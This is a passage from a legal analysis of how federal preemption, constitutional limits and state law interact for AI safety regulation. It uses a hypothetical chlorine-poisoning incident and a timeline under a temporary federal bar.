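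Under the second statute, the developer's only remaining defence is implied preemption. The developer could have sent the state a report without endangering its licence, so it has no impossibility defence. It might argue that state reports obstruct a federal plan to keep weaknesses in AI systems secret, but it would need evidence that such a plan existed. The negligence suit resembles *Levine* if the developer could have added a safeguard or a warning without permission. If it needed permission to change anything, the suit looks more like *Mensing* and *Bartlett*, and the customers would probably lose unless they could point to a duty the developer could have met without permission.

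Where federal jurisdiction is exclusive, a state rule awarding damages after an accident is more likely to survive than a duty to send regular information to a state regulator, which is the reverse of the usual order. The reporting duty resembles supervision, which *Watters* and *Rice* kept from the states, while the damages rule resembles the suits that survived in *Silkwood* and *Cuomo*. A judge who reasoned as Judge Gibbons did about gambling might uphold the reporting duty as well. The customers' case would be weaker if the statute did not preserve the jurisdiction of state courts, because they could not use Judge Porter's argument about fraud suits.

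If the federal rule sets only a minimum standard, both cases can proceed, but the developer can still show the jury its test result. It might also argue, as Honda did, that the federal office deliberately let developers choose how their models handle equipment faults. That would be hard to show, because the testers never looked at the subject.

The attorney general could improve her chances under the first statute by adding a claim based on the developer's own statements. If the developer's sales contract promised that the model would shut down safely when a sensor failed, the water company could rely on *Wolens* to sue for breach of contract. The attorney general's suit for deception would be less secure, because the *Wolens* Court rejected the claim under the consumer fraud statute.

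### The same accident under a three-year bar

Now suppose that Congress passes the first statute on 1 July 2027, with a clause ending the bar on state requirements after three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect |
| 1 July 2027 | The federal statute takes effect, and states have to stop enforcing extra requirements |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty is due to begin, but the state cannot enforce it |
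| 10 March 2028 | The model passes the federal test |
| 15 May 2028 | Chlorine injures 40 customers |
| 18 May 2028 | The state's 72-hour reporting deadline passes |
| 15 May 2030 | The time limit for injury suits runs out in states that allow two years, such as California and Illinois |
| 1 July 2030 | The federal bar expires |

In a state that allows two years to sue, the customers' time runs out 47 days before the bar ends. In New York, which generally allows three years, they would have until May 2031. A three-year pause in state law can therefore permanently end some people's claims.

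Even customers who are still in time to sue may have no claim. If the federal clause provides that no state may "impose" a requirement during the three years, the developer owed the customers no state duty in May 2028, and the clause's expiry cannot create one afterwards. If the clause only stops states from enforcing their laws, the customers can argue that the duty existed all along. The attorney general faces the same question about the missed report. The developer would argue that it is unfair to punish a company for ignoring a rule that federal law had barred the state from enforcing, and a court might well agree.

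Congress could solve this by exempting injury suits from the bar or by pausing the time limits for filing them while the bar lasts. A state can solve part of the problem itself with a general law that pauses the time limit whenever federal law temporarily blocks a claim. It can also pass a stronger law now, to take effect the day a federal bar ends. The June draft would have allowed this because it only stopped states from enforcing their laws. The FRONTIER Act's bar has no end date and covers adopting new laws as well as enforcing them.

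### Conflicting state rules

The most common objection to all these designs is that developers would face 50 sets of rules, but so far the state laws have become more alike. New York amended the RAISE Act to copy California's revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that follow industry practice had become law.

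State rules can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. It has to fill in two forms, but states could remove that duplication by accepting each other's reports, as SB 53 allows for federal ones. Developers can comply with many rules about a chatbot's behaviour by changing its settings according to the user's location, much as betting companies already block users by state.

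The objection is much stronger against rules on training. One state could require a developer to remove a category of data that another state required it to keep, and the developer could not easily satisfy both with a single model. States that want to avoid such conflicts, and the federal bar they would invite, should not regulate training methods.

Negligence suits raise a different problem because a developer cannot know in advance what juries in 50 states will consider careful. Car makers have faced this problem for decades, but their products behave more predictably. A chatbot may fail one user by refusing to discuss suicide and harm another by discussing it. Texas law offers a compromise that states could adapt. It presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a compulsory federal safety standard that governed the risk. The injured person can overcome the presumption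 by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Federal law could preempt the withholding argument under *Buckman*, but proving that the standard was inadequate does not require proof of fraud on an agency.

### Small firms

Trahan's office complained that California's training data law applies to every developer, including start-ups and open-source projects. A size threshold answers this objection for duties such as audits and safety frameworks. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office makes the same argument for the FRONTIER Act, which ties its duties to heavy spending on AI.

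General duties apply to companies of any size. Even a two-person company can commit fraud or negligence, and its customers deserve a remedy if it does. Rules on use are harder to justify for small businesses, because they often fall on a business that bought a model it cannot inspect. A clinic, for example, is the wrong defendant for an error that only the developer could have prevented. A state could let the clinic recover its losses from the developer, but the developer would raise the same preemption defences.

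### Free speech and interstate commerce

A state law that avoids preemption can still violate the Constitution. Duties to publish are the most vulnerable to free speech claims. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism, because the state was probably forcing companies to take positions on controversial questions. A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

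The state would answer that it wants facts, such as which tests the developer ran and what went wrong. Courts are more willing to let states require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. A rule requiring confidential incident reports is easier to defend on this ground than one requiring published risk assessments. Suits over false advertising are safer still, because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. Suits over what a chatbot told a user remain uncertain.

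The Commerce Clause limits state laws that discriminate against business from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. In the 2023 pork case, the Supreme Court rejected an almost automatic rule against state laws that change how companies operate elsewhere. But six justices thought courts could weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. New York may have more trouble here than California. Bullock notes that practical and constitutional limits may stop a New York agency from regulating Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

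A state can reduce this risk by tying its rules to people within its borders, for example by requiring reports only of incidents that injure its residents. But it then gets no reports of failures elsewhere that could later harm them. Even without a federal AI statute, the Justice Department can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. Jung points out that such suits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department faces greater difficulties unless a company has sued first, as xAI did in Colorado.
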